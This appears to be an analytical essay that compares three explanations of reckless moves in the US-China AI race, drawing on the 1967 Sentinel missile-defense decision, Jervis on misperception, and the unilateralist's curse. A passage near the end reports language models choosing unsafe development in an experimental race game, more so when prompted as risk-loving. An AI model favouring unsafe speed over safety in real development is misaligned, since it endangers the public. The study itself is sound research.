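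On September 18, 1967, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave a speech in San Francisco about antiballistic missiles (ABMs), which are designed to shoot down incoming missiles. He argued that a large ABM system against the Soviet Union would be useless because the Soviets would build more warheads to overcome it, the United States would respond, and both would spend billions of dollars without becoming safer. He then announced that the United States would build a smaller system, later called Sentinel, against China. Afterward, he warned of the "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons and said there would be pressure to expand the system he had just announced.

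In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued against building a large missile defense system, then announced a smaller one in the same speech. He expected the smaller system to grow into a large one, so his argument seemed to count against both. In *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), a former student of Morton Halperin, the scholar best known for studying the decision, ranked the speech among the strangest by any defense secretary.

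There was a strategic case for missile defense. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed developments that had made the question urgent. The Soviet Union was deploying protected long-range missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast the year before, and it had started to build an anti-ballistic missile system around Moscow. China was testing missiles too. The Soviet buildup was worrying but still within the "higher than expected" case that American planners had allowed for.

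President Lyndon Johnson had also tried to bargain with Moscow. In his budget message of January 1967, he asked Congress for money to deploy an ABM system but said he would delay the decision to start building it while he sought talks on limiting strategic arms. That could have been a sensible move if he thought the system might be useful as a threat.

The domestic pressure is equally well documented. Nine months before the speech, Johnson met McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in Austin. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), McNamara and the chiefs had settled everything except five major issues, including missile defense. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, writes that the administration decided to deploy under pressure from the chiefs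 and from hawks in Congress. With a presidential election due in 1968, people joked that Sentinel was a defense against American Republicans, not Chinese Communists. According to Time's *The ABM*, which repeats the joke, domestic politics counted at least as much as international factors.

Tsebelis's method gives a simple account of the compromise. Suppose a large system would have lost Johnson 5 units in the rivalry with Moscow and gained him 4 at home, while a small one would have lost him 1 and gained him 3. The large system would leave him 1 unit worse off than building nothing, and the small one would leave him 2 units better off. An observer who sees only the rivalry would expect him to build neither. But this example shows only that the account is coherent, because the numbers were chosen with his decision already known.

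Morton Halperin insists in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* that there were several separate decisions and actions to explain, which is helpful because the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The domestic explanation has the better evidence for the decision to deploy anything at all. McNamara himself said that the grounds were marginal. According to a later US Department of Defense memorandum, none of the programs then under discussion, "including SENTINEL, was necessary". The same memorandum described Sentinel as the most useful of them and said it had strengthened the department's case for rejecting more expensive ones. That helped the department in a debate in Washington rather than in a contest with China or the Soviet Union.

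The memorandum leaves room for strategic motives, since its author also considered $5 billion a reasonable price for the protection. But a modest domestic gain could tip a decision that was nearly even on strategic grounds.

It is less clear why the administration presented Sentinel as a defense against China. The National Security Archive gives a strategic explanation, that McNamara emphasized a different enemy because the administration did not want to speed up the arms race with the Soviet Union. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* compares explanations based on the national interest, bureaucratic politics, the military-industrial complex and domestic politics, and concludes that the public rationale depended on each president's political needs at home. Both explanations could be true. A small system against China would alarm Moscow less than a large one, and would also let Johnson tell hawks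 that he had built something while McNamara told everyone else that it was limited.

The early construction casts doubt on the claim that the system was meant to defend against China. According to *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the first chapter of Halperin's book on bureaucratic politics, it looked no different from the start of a system to protect American cities from a large Soviet attack. The chiefs and leading senators, including Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said openly that they expected it to become one. McNamara kept saying that it was meant for China, and Johnson said nothing about its purpose.

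Halperin's lesson from these contradictions does not fit neatly with Tsebelis. He thinks that an analyst who treats the government as one decision-maker must invent a very odd set of national interests to explain why its officials contradicted each other. In his view, officials wanted different things, and the government's actions resulted from their struggle to get them. Such an outcome need not be anybody's best choice. McNamara would have preferred no large system, the chiefs wanted one, and the country got a small system that looked like the beginning of a large one.

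Tsebelis could still be right about Johnson. A president who wanted to avoid an open break with the chiefs, Congress or his own defense secretary might have found Sentinel the best option across all his arenas, even if nobody else liked it. To show this, a historian would need evidence of how Johnson compared his options before he chose. McNamara's speech cannot provide that evidence, because he was speaking partly for a president with whom he may have disagreed. Reporters speculated at the time that others in the administration had overruled McNamara at the last minute.

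Putnam's model fits Johnson's position in January better than it fits the announcement in September. In January he was considering talks with Moscow, and any treaty would have needed approval from two thirds of the Senate. In September he acted without an agreement, so the Senate had nothing to ratify. Senators could still punish him for a decision they disliked, but that threat was a linked payoff, not a limit on which treaties he could sign.

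In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, replaced Sentinel with a system called Safeguard, whose stated purpose was to protect American missiles from a Soviet first strike. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* attributes the new rationale to the difference between Nixon's domestic situation and Johnson's. The change of president is a weak test of that explanation, because the strategic situation had changed too. The Defense Department had predicted that China would launch an intercontinental missile late in 1967, but China had still not done so, according to the later memorandum. A president who cared only about foreign threats would also have had reason to stop talking about China.

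## The view that the choice is a mistake

The Pentagon's forecast of an early Chinese missile launch, part of the background to Sentinel, was wrong. When a government acts on a bad forecast, its choice may bring no hidden gain in any arena.

The First World War is a good example. Jervis (1988) notes in *War and Misperception* that all the participants expected a short war. He argues that the kaiser, the emperor and the czar would have preferred to make concessions if they had known what four years of fighting would bring. All three monarchies fell, and no gain in domestic politics could have made up for that.

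Jervis also warns that a false belief may make no difference to the choice. Germany expected Britain to stay neutral in 1914, but he thinks Germany would probably have fought even if it had known Britain would join the war. To call a move in the AI race a mistake, one has to show that a belief was wrong and that a correct one would have changed the choice. The false belief may still have been reasonable given the evidence.

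### Misreading the rival

Jervis thinks that states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders who mean no harm assume that everyone knows it. As American troops advanced toward the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene in self-defense, because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

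Such beliefs are hard to change. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argues that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognize playing cards whose suits and colors did not match, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. A government that is sure its rival is rushing to build superintelligence could likewise interpret every new data center as evidence that it is right.

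Some China specialists think Washington is making this error. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. Alvin Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, describes a stag hunt in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The United States chases superintelligence alone, while China collects hares by putting cheaper AI to work in factories and hospitals. He offered some evidence in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing turned them down, although he thinks they are about twice as good as Huawei's. He said a country in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought them. But he also said that Beijing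 wanted to build up its own chipmakers, and a government preparing for a long race might refuse the chips for the same reason.

Better information might not end the race. According to NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, technological competition between the two countries comes from their different preferences about world order. Jervis describes an earlier conflict of this kind, in which the United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats in the 1930s. Misperceptions were common, but the threats mostly revealed that their goals were incompatible. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China.

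Assuming the worst about a rival can also be prudent. Suppose being unprepared for a hostile rival would do a government 10 units of harm, and an unnecessary race would do it 2. The government should then race if it thinks the chance of hostility is above one in six. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, similarly argued that if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, an arms buildup would only waste money. The argument is much weaker when the race itself is dangerous. If an unnecessary race would also do 10 units of harm, the government should race only if it thinks hostility is more likely than not.

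### A finish line that may not exist

The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, but that AI competition has no comparable endpoint. In their view, a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently.

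A wrong belief about the prize can make a government misread the game. The RAND example with a shared harm of 1 unit was a prisoner's dilemma because coming first was worth much more than coming second (10 units against 2). But suppose the loser soon catches up, so that coming second is really worth 7. The gain from speed then falls from 2 units to 0.75, which is less than the harm, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A government that still believes in the larger prize will accelerate against a cautious rival and get 8.25 units, when it would have got 8.5 by holding back.

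Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge leaks to competitors, so a leader who speeds up can speed them up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed everyone else that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Arbel and Tokson think those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are much harder to copy.

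Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, divides the race into several contests. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he suggests that the United States could lead in the most advanced models while China leads in spreading cheaper ones and in applying AI to machines and factories. Kahl still thinks the United States should compete to build the most advanced models. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre want Washington to supply its AI companies with computing power and energy, and to enforce export controls strictly. Their concern is that the United States may win the contest over advanced models but lose the others.

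The best argument for a finish line is that AI could soon improve itself. If capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead has a lead of about 19 percent. If it doubles every month, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable, which might be enough to stop anyone else from catching up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth will be so fast, because returns usually diminish and because chips and electricity would become bottlenecks, but their view is also a forecast. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) observes that the effect of AGI on the rivalry has received comparatively little rigorous attention, so belief in a finish line is better described as unproven than as a known error.

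It is also unclear what Washington wants from winning. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025), Kahl says that American officials and analysts broadly agree on competing with China but not on what outcome they want. Some hope that the Communist Party will collapse, while others, including Kahl, want the United States to stay secure and in control of its own affairs. A sprint could be a mistake if the goal is American security and autonomy, but not if the goal is the party's collapse.

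### Trusting one's own safety work

A developer can be right about its rivals and about the prize and still overrate its ability to keep its system safe. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this error can greatly reduce a state's expected payoff. Suppose a state thinks catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good, and that its equally capable rival is pausing. If a winner that races has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the state should pause too. But if it believes its chance is 95 percent, it will race, expecting a payoff of about 0.57, compared with 0.5 from pausing, when its real expected payoff from racing is about 0.08.

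Several developers can each hold a consistent view of the danger even though they cannot all be right. Imagine five companies equally likely to win the race. All put the overall chance of disaster at 10 percent, but each thinks the chance would be 2 percent if it won and 12 percent if one of the others did. Each company's figures are consistent, because one fifth of 2 plus four fifths of 12 is 10. But if every company were right about itself, the overall chance would be 2 percent. So even without knowing how dangerous AI is, an observer can tell that at least one company is wrong, but not which.

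People who feel trapped may become overconfident. Jervis suggests that leaders who are pessimistic about diplomacy and their long-run military position may exaggerate their chances of winning a war now, because otherwise they would face an intolerable dilemma. By the same reasoning, a chief executive convinced that nobody can stop the AI race has a strong motive to believe that good engineering can make it safe.

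### Why the most optimistic developer goes first

Even if developers have no bias, the ones that act are likely to have underestimated the danger. Suppose that a system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that each of five developers would build it only if it thought the chance was below 5 percent. Their estimates are 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 percent. The average is right and four of the five hold back, but the developer with the lowest estimate builds the system.

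Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a general version. A project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error of its own, and goes ahead if the result is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead with a harmful project is

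1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

When *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 percent with four agents, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten. Every agent in the model wants only the common good, so the result does not depend on greed or on pressure from voters or investors.

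Agents who understand the problem can correct for it by asking what the project would be worth if theirs were the most favorable estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case in which projects are as likely to be good as bad. If only one agent could act, it should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two could, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. An honest developer that ignores how many others are considering the same step therefore makes a mistake, even if its estimate was as careful as theirs.

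The model fits AI only in part. It assumes that a project has the same value whoever undertakes it, while many developers think it matters greatly who builds the most powerful systems. It also assumes that developers' errors are independent. If all five developers in the example shared the same error, the chance of a wrong decision would fall back to 16 percent, but a wrong decision would mean all five going ahead together. Selection also explains who starts a race better than it explains why the others follow.

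This selection may begin before anyone estimates a project's value. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot undertake a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. Someone who decided ten years ago that advanced AI was too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running an AI company now.

Someone who acts alone may still be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many mavericks in history did good through their defiance. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with the same access would probably have disapproved.

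### Do actors correct their mistakes?

Tsebelis replies that an actor who recognizes a mistake will presumably correct it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, according to Bostrom et al., started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, which continued without him.

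Other actors never get a clear sign that they were wrong. Suppose that each launch of a new model carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the developer believes it is 0.1 percent. The chance that ten launches in a row go well is about 90 percent at the true rate and 99 percent at the developer's. Ten safe launches are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the developer is right, which is almost no evidence, and it slightly favors the wrong estimate. Each success will make the developer a little more confident until the disaster happens.

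A government that always races never sees how its rival would have responded to restraint. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) studies how false beliefs about untried moves can survive among rational people. Its example is a law of Hammurabi under which an accused man jumped into the river and was considered guilty if he drowned. If the law had threatened criminals with lightning instead, young people would have committed a few crimes and discovered that lightning didn't strike them. But an accuser has to make a false accusation to learn that the river is as likely to drown the innocent as the guilty. Crimes are rare under the law, so accusers seldom get a chance to use what they learn, and testing the belief isn't worth the risk.

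The same paper describes a game in which three players move in turn. Each can pass, or stop the game and take 1 unit for itself. If all three pass, each gets 2. The second player may stop every time because it wrongly expects the third to stop. It never finds out it is wrong, because the third never gets a turn. The first player then does best to stop, and everyone misses the larger payoff. Governments in a stag hunt could be stuck in a similar way, and a race that happens only once gives them even less reason to experiment.

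A mistaken belief that a rival is racing can also come true. Arbel and Tokson argue that treating AI as a race may create one, since each side's investment looks threatening to the other and prompts more investment. A government that then says "they are racing" is correct, but it may not notice its own part in this. Jervis offers a reason, which is that leaders usually blame others' unwelcome behavior on the others' internal motives rather than on their own earlier actions.

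Some race moves are easier to correct. A government can change an export rule, for instance, after seeing who buys the chips.

### When a linked arena shapes belief

A linked arena sometimes affects a choice by changing what the actor believes. In the RAND stag hunt with a shared harm of 3 units, a linked payoff of 0.5 is too small to justify accelerating against a cautious rival, because accelerating brings 5.5 units and holding back brings 6. But suppose the donors or officials who provide this payoff also persuade the government that the harm is only 2 units. The government now expects 6.5 units from accelerating, so it goes ahead. It actually gets 5.5 units, including the linked payoff, half a unit less than it would have got by holding back.

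In this case, Tsebelis would be right that the observer had missed an arena, but the choice would still be a mistake. A leader in a true nested game knows how the move sets them back in the race and accepts the setback, but this leader doesn't see it.

Some people certainly have a motive for such beliefs. Graylin writes that AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money, are the loudest supporters of the idea that the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea took hold in Washington. People can also talk themselves into a belief. Jervis notes that some leaders form their views to match what they have already done, and that people exaggerate the value of a goal to justify the effort they have put into it.

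But having a motive to believe something doesn't show that the motive caused the belief. In 1968 Jervis was skeptical about how common wishful thinking was, and thought much of the evidence for it showed people seeing what they expected to see. In one experiment he cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Presumably they did not want to see violence, but their training had made it familiar. Regardless of salary, an engineer who spends every day with models that behave well might come to expect good behavior for the same reason.

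Some people who talk about the race may not believe in it. Arbel and Tokson warn that the race can provide "a convenient alibi" for developers that neglect safety. An executive who privately thinks the race is a myth, but talks about it to please investors, is playing a nested game and is not mistaken about the race.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

The reckless move may also be one that nobody chose as a whole. Suppose three directors of an AI company agree to launch a model only if it is safe and a rival is about to launch. One thinks the model is safe but no rival is close to launching. Another thinks a rival is close but the model is unsafe. The third thinks both conditions hold. Two of the three oppose the launch. But if the directors vote on safety at one meeting and on the rival at another, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company launches.

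In larger organizations, different people control different steps. Researchers may train a model assuming that the safety team will stop it if it is dangerous, while the safety team tests only for the dangers on its list and the sales team promises customers a date. Each group may do its own job sensibly. Halperin's account of Sentinel is similar.

This is a different claim from Tsebelis's. In a nested game, an actor compares its options across arenas and picks the best one, so the explanation works only if somebody made that comparison. The three directors never compared launching with waiting. Tsebelis's approach might explain why a sales manager promised an early date, but calling the launch the company's best choice would mean inventing a decision that nobody made. The outcome also doesn't require any false belief about the race, so it isn't quite a mistake in the sense used so far, although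 the directors could be blamed for their voting procedure.

Rivals easily misread such outcomes because each tends to see the other as more centralized and disciplined than it is. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. According to Jervis, each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and the other side's were carrying out official policy, so both grew more suspicious.

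Graylin thinks Washington makes the same error about Chinese AI. Chinese companies have released many models for anyone to download, which can look like a national plan to spread Chinese technology. He attributes the releases to competition. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. He adds that the Chinese state can still direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and that it recently pushed some to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

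## How the three explanations can be told apart

In 1983 the Labour party lost Bermondsey, one of its safest seats in the London area. Its member of parliament, Bob Mellish, had resigned under pressure from local activists. They chose their own leader as the candidate to replace him, and the Liberal candidate won by about nine thousand votes. The activists may have been building the reputation for toughness that Tsebelis describes, may have cared little about the seat, or may have wrongly assumed that Labour couldn't lose there. The result fits all three explanations, and a risky AI launch or chip sale is often just as ambiguous.

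### The objection that the theory cannot fail

The main objection to the nested games explanation is that an analyst can always find some arena in which a move helped the person who made it. Politicians have voters, donors and party colleagues, and executives have investors, employees and customers. Suppose an analyst checks ten arenas after a move, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of showing a gain by accident. The chance of finding at least one gain is then 89 percent, even if none of the ten influenced the decision. If the analyst had named one arena beforehand, the chance of an accidental gain there would have been 20 percent.

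In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*, Green and Shapiro (1994) made a similar charge against rational-choice research on politics in general. They argued that many of its tests were too flawed to count, and that the sound ones mostly either undermined the theory or confirmed something banal. One flaw was after-the-fact theorizing, in which a theorist whose prediction fails changes the assumptions about what the actor wanted or knew until the theory fits. They complained that it was "not obvious what sorts of behaviors, in principle, could fail to be explained" (quoted in Johnson 1996, *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*). They proposed stating a credible rival hypothesis in advance, so that everyone would know what counted as evidence against the theory.

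Tsebelis's model of the Labour party is open to this charge. Hovi's (1992) joint review of three books, titled *Patrick Dunleavy* after the first book's author, describes how Tsebelis built the model. He began with a single game between an MP and the activists, in which rational activists would not have behaved as the real ones did. He then added the party's National Executive Committee as a third player, let the game repeat, made the players unsure about each other, and placed the game inside the competition between parties. After these four changes, the activists' behavior counted as rational.

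Hovi admires this method of starting with the simplest model and adding detail step by step. A skeptic could describe the same four steps as changing a theory until it fits. We can settle this by checking whether the finished model predicts anything that Tsebelis did not use to build it. Hovi is puzzled that Tsebelis dropped the mathematics just as the model became complicated. Exact conditions for the equilibrium would have sharpened the conclusions and made it clearer what evidence could refute them.

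Other reviewers were favorable but noticed limits. In the tribute *Reading Political Institutions as a Game*, Zucchini, a friend of Tsebelis, calls the book a creative use of game theory but "not yet true cross-national comparison". Alexopoulos (2005), reviewing the Greek translation in *Γιώργος Τσεμπελής, Εμφωλευμένα παίγνια*, points out that Tsebelis claims rationality for only some decisions. The theory applies when people can recognize their goals, the means available and the rules that connect them. This condition makes the theory more modest, but it is unclear whether a developer building something that nobody fully understands meets it.

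Johnson concedes that Green and Shapiro's criticism is partly right, since theory in the field had developed faster than testing. But he thinks they misunderstood how such theories work. The assumption that people pursue their goals consistently and efficiently predicts almost nothing by itself, so a theorist has to specify the goals, the information and the attitude to risk for each case. If the resulting model fails, the theorist can reasonably revise those details and keep the assumption. He adds that Green and Shapiro demanded rival hypotheses without offering a rival theory to produce them. *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996) contains thirteen essays on the dispute and a rejoinder, and the dispute was still going when Hindmoor (2010) surveyed it in *'Major Combat Operations Have Ended'?*.

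Johnson's reply defends a research tradition well, but it is a poor defense of any particular explanation. Nobody can refute the claim that some linked arena explains a reckless race move. But evidence could refute the claim that a developer launched a model in March because it was selling shares in April, for example if it showed that the developer had fixed the launch date before planning the sale.

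The other two explanations have the same weakness. A defender of the single-arena view can always suppose that the actor feared its rival a little more, and someone who calls the move a mistake can always suppose that the actor held another false belief.

### What should change when payoffs change

Tsebelis defends the theory by arguing that it predicts changes in behavior. When payoffs or institutions change, actors should change their strategies, so political context matters "in predictable ways". The French vote transfers fit this prediction.

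The RAND stag hunt with a shared harm of 3 units illustrates what such a prediction would look like in a race. A government there holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above (2 + *d*)/3, where *d* is its linked payoff. Suppose five governments, each in its own two-player race, put this chance at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent. If each has a linked payoff of 0.2, only the government at 70 percent accelerates. If the linked payoff rises to 0.6 and the race itself stays the same, all but the government at 90 percent accelerate.

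An analyst who doesn't know how much each government trusts its rival can still predict that more governments will accelerate. But the most trusting government won't change its behavior, so one government's failure to respond is only weak evidence against the theory.

### Five tests

This reasoning suggests five tests, and the three explanations make different predictions in each.

| Test | The race alone explains the move | A linked arena explains it | It is a mistake |
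|---|---|---|---|
| Name the linked arena before examining the move | The named arena doesn't help to predict the move | The named arena helps to predict it | The actor's false beliefs help to predict it |
| Measure the linked payoff without using the move as evidence | There may be no gain | The gain exceeds the loss in the race | The gain, if any, is smaller than the loss |
| Watch the linked arena change while the race does not | Behavior stays the same | Behavior shifts with the linked payoff | Behavior stays the same unless beliefs change |
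| Compare actors in the same race that have different linked arenas | Differences follow positions in the race | Differences follow linked payoffs | Differences follow beliefs |
| Look for moves that hurt the actor in the race | There should be none | They occur where they pay elsewhere | They occur, but stop once the actor sees the harm |

Naming the arena first mainly keeps the analyst from choosing one afterward to fit the moves. Someone studying developers could list their funding rounds and share sales before looking up when they launched models or dropped safety commitments. This is hard with famous decisions, because everyone already knows what happened, but the analyst can still work out the likely arena from half of the cases and test it on the other half.

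The linked payoff must also be measurable. In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, Hodgson (2012) separates two claims that people often confuse. The claim that people maximize observable payoffs, such as money, is testable, and he considers it false as a general rule. The claim that they maximize utility is untestable because nobody can observe utility, and it can be made to fit any behavior, even that of other organisms. A nested-games explanation can therefore be tested if it appeals to votes, donations or investment, but it explains nothing if it appeals to an executive's unseen satisfaction.

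A gain measured in dollars still has to be compared with the danger, and the actor's other choices may help with that. Suppose a company once turned down a $50 million contract because it would have had to skip a safety test, and later skips a similar test for a $5 million contract. Unless the company has become much more desperate for money, the second contract is a poor explanation for skipping the test.

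A well-timed change in the linked arena is the most informative test. A president who wins a final term no longer needs votes for reelection, but the rival state is just as far ahead or behind as it was the day before. A president who was accelerating to win votes should now slow down, while one who was accelerating from fear of the rival should carry on. However, actors can see elections and share sales coming and may adjust months earlier. A rival may also release a new model in the same week, and then nobody can tell which event mattered.

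Even a clear shift does not rule out a mistake. The donors or investors may have shaped what the actor believed about the danger, and the actor may drop that belief when they leave.

Comparing different actors doesn't require waiting for an event, but the developers that most need investors' money are often the ones that are behind, and being behind is itself a reason to hurry. A fair comparison therefore requires two developers that are about equally advanced, only one of which is raising money. It also matters who moved first, because a government with no linked payoff may be responding to a rival that has one.

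Moves that hurt the actor in the race, such as the chip sale, count against the single-arena explanation, but they don't by themselves favor nested games over mistakes. A government might sell the chips because it wrongly believes the sale will slow its rival. Its behavior after learning otherwise is better evidence. It has a reason to stop if the sale was a mistake, but a reason to continue, and perhaps to look for a new justification, if a linked payoff makes up for the loss.

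### How much unsafe play needs no linked arena

To judge whether investors or voters explain a risky move, it helps to know how many risks people take without either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

This is the game described earlier, in which unsafe development earns more in every round but adds to the winner's risk at the end. An unsafe choice also moves a company forward by 1.5 steps instead of one. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and companies that tie share the prize. A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The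 probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

The game has no voters or investors, so nobody outside the race rewards a player for being unsafe. People still chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalyzed the data.

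Some of this was sensible. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a company that is always safe against an always-safe rival ties and earns 59 units. If it is unsafe just once, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so its expected payoff is about 99 units. The race itself can therefore make a limited amount of recklessness worthwhile even when constant recklessness would be disastrous.

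But Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, although they had predicted before the experiment that players would be safer at 90 percent. In their evolutionary model, where successful strategies spread, unsafe play at the main setting falls from 98 to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. To fit the players' behavior, they had to assume a great deal of noise in how strategies spread. So the payoffs of the race explain part of the behavior, and error or habit may explain a good part of the rest.

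When the two companies were level and a player had just made a safe choice, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect of being ahead is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Still, an observer doesn't need a linked arena to explain why a developer takes more risks after a rival's launch.

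*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, put language models into the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices among seven models ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Every model faced the same payoffs, so linked arenas cannot account for the differences. Two AI companies may likewise behave differently in the same race for reasons that have nothing to do with their investors.

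Misunderstanding may account for some of the models' behavior. In a separate audit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but only 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Telling a model that the company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a test of risk attitudes taken before the game barely predicted how unsafely they played. That counts a little against explaining a reckless move by a founder's love of risk, although the prompts aren't equivalent to a personality because they are instructions.

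Neither experiment tests nested games directly. An experimenter could do so by keeping the race unchanged and having a third person, playing an investor, pay some of the companies a bonus for each unsafe round. The difference in unsafe play between companies with and without the bonus would then measure the effect of the linked payoff.

### Calculation, habit and mental load

Behavior can spread from one arena to another even when no payoff connects them. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (2010), Bednar, Chen and colleagues studied this with 212 students at the University of Michigan. Some played one game with one partner. Others played two different games at once, each with a different partner, for at least 200 rounds. These players earned the sum of their payoffs from the two games, and neither partner could reward or punish what happened in the other game.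 A player who only calculated payoffs would have had no reason to let one game affect how they played the other.

The experiment used four games: a prisoner's dilemma, an easy game in which the selfish choice is best for both players, and two games in which the players do best by taking turns. In the games other than the easy one, pairs of students reached the best pattern of play 54 percent of the time when they had one game and 36 percent when they had two.

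Playing two games at once may be too much to think about, so that players fall back on the simplest choice, or a habit from one game may carry over into the other. Bednar and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by changing the second game. Both players were selfish in 46 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when the second game was the easy one, compared with 23 percent when it was the one with the stronger incentive to take turns. The easy game needs hardly any thought, since students took about 0.6 seconds per round when they played it alone. Mental load is therefore an unlikely explanation, and habit is a better one.

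That difference could be chance (*p* = 0.10), but a clearer result points the same way. In the game with the weaker incentive to take turns, both players cooperated in 31 percent of rounds if they were also playing the prisoner's dilemma, and in 11 percent if their other game strongly rewarded turn-taking. There was also some evidence of mental load, as selfishness in the prisoner's dilemma rose to 39 percent when it was paired with the game that had produced the most erratic play on its own. These comparisons rest on small numbers of independent groups, but the 2012 journal version also reports that play in one game depended on the other in predictable directions.

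In the AI race, the same behavior in two arenas does not show that an actor weighed them together. A company that made its fortune by releasing unfinished consumer software and fixing it later might release AI models the same way, even if its investors would be happy for it to wait. An overloaded government might treat AI as another arms race because its officials already know that policy.

A habit should persist for some time after the payoff that created it has gone, whereas a calculated move should stop when it no longer benefits the actor. Calculation can also lead an actor to behave in opposite ways in different arenas. In Zucchini's example, a politician can cooperate in the legislature and be tough in the election. Simple carry-over would make the politician's behavior in the two more alike.

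### What people say about their motives

What the people involved say about their motives is weak evidence, though asking them would be easier. Johnson discusses surveys of white Americans on court-ordered busing to desegregate schools. Self-interest seemed to have little to do with people's opinions, but it had a significant effect on who joined the protests. He suggests that this is not surprising, because stating an opinion in a survey takes almost no effort and may impress family and friends, while protesting takes time and effort. Someone who relied on the surveys would have missed the role self-interest played in people's behavior.

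Public statements about AI also have an audience, often in the linked arena. A president who approves a project to please donors would rather tell voters that it will beat a rival state. Suppose that leaders who really fear the rival mention it 95 percent of the time, and leaders who are pleasing donors mention it 80 percent of the time. The claim then raises the odds that the fear is real by only about a fifth. An embarrassing admission is stronger evidence. If donor-driven leaders admitted their motive 10 percent of the time, and other leaders claimed that motive only 1 percent of the time, the admission would raise the odds that donors were behind the decision tenfold.

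People also write memoirs knowing how things turned out, so a former official may remember a lucky guess as a plan, or a political favor as a strategic necessity. Even with detailed memoirs, Lagerspetz could not settle why the Finnish Socialists had refused to switch.

Leaked messages may not show the writer's real reasons, even though the writer did not expect the public to read them. The writer may have chosen whatever argument would persuade colleagues. An engineer who wants to launch a model might tell the finance department about investors and the research department about a rival lab. The leaker also chooses which messages to release.

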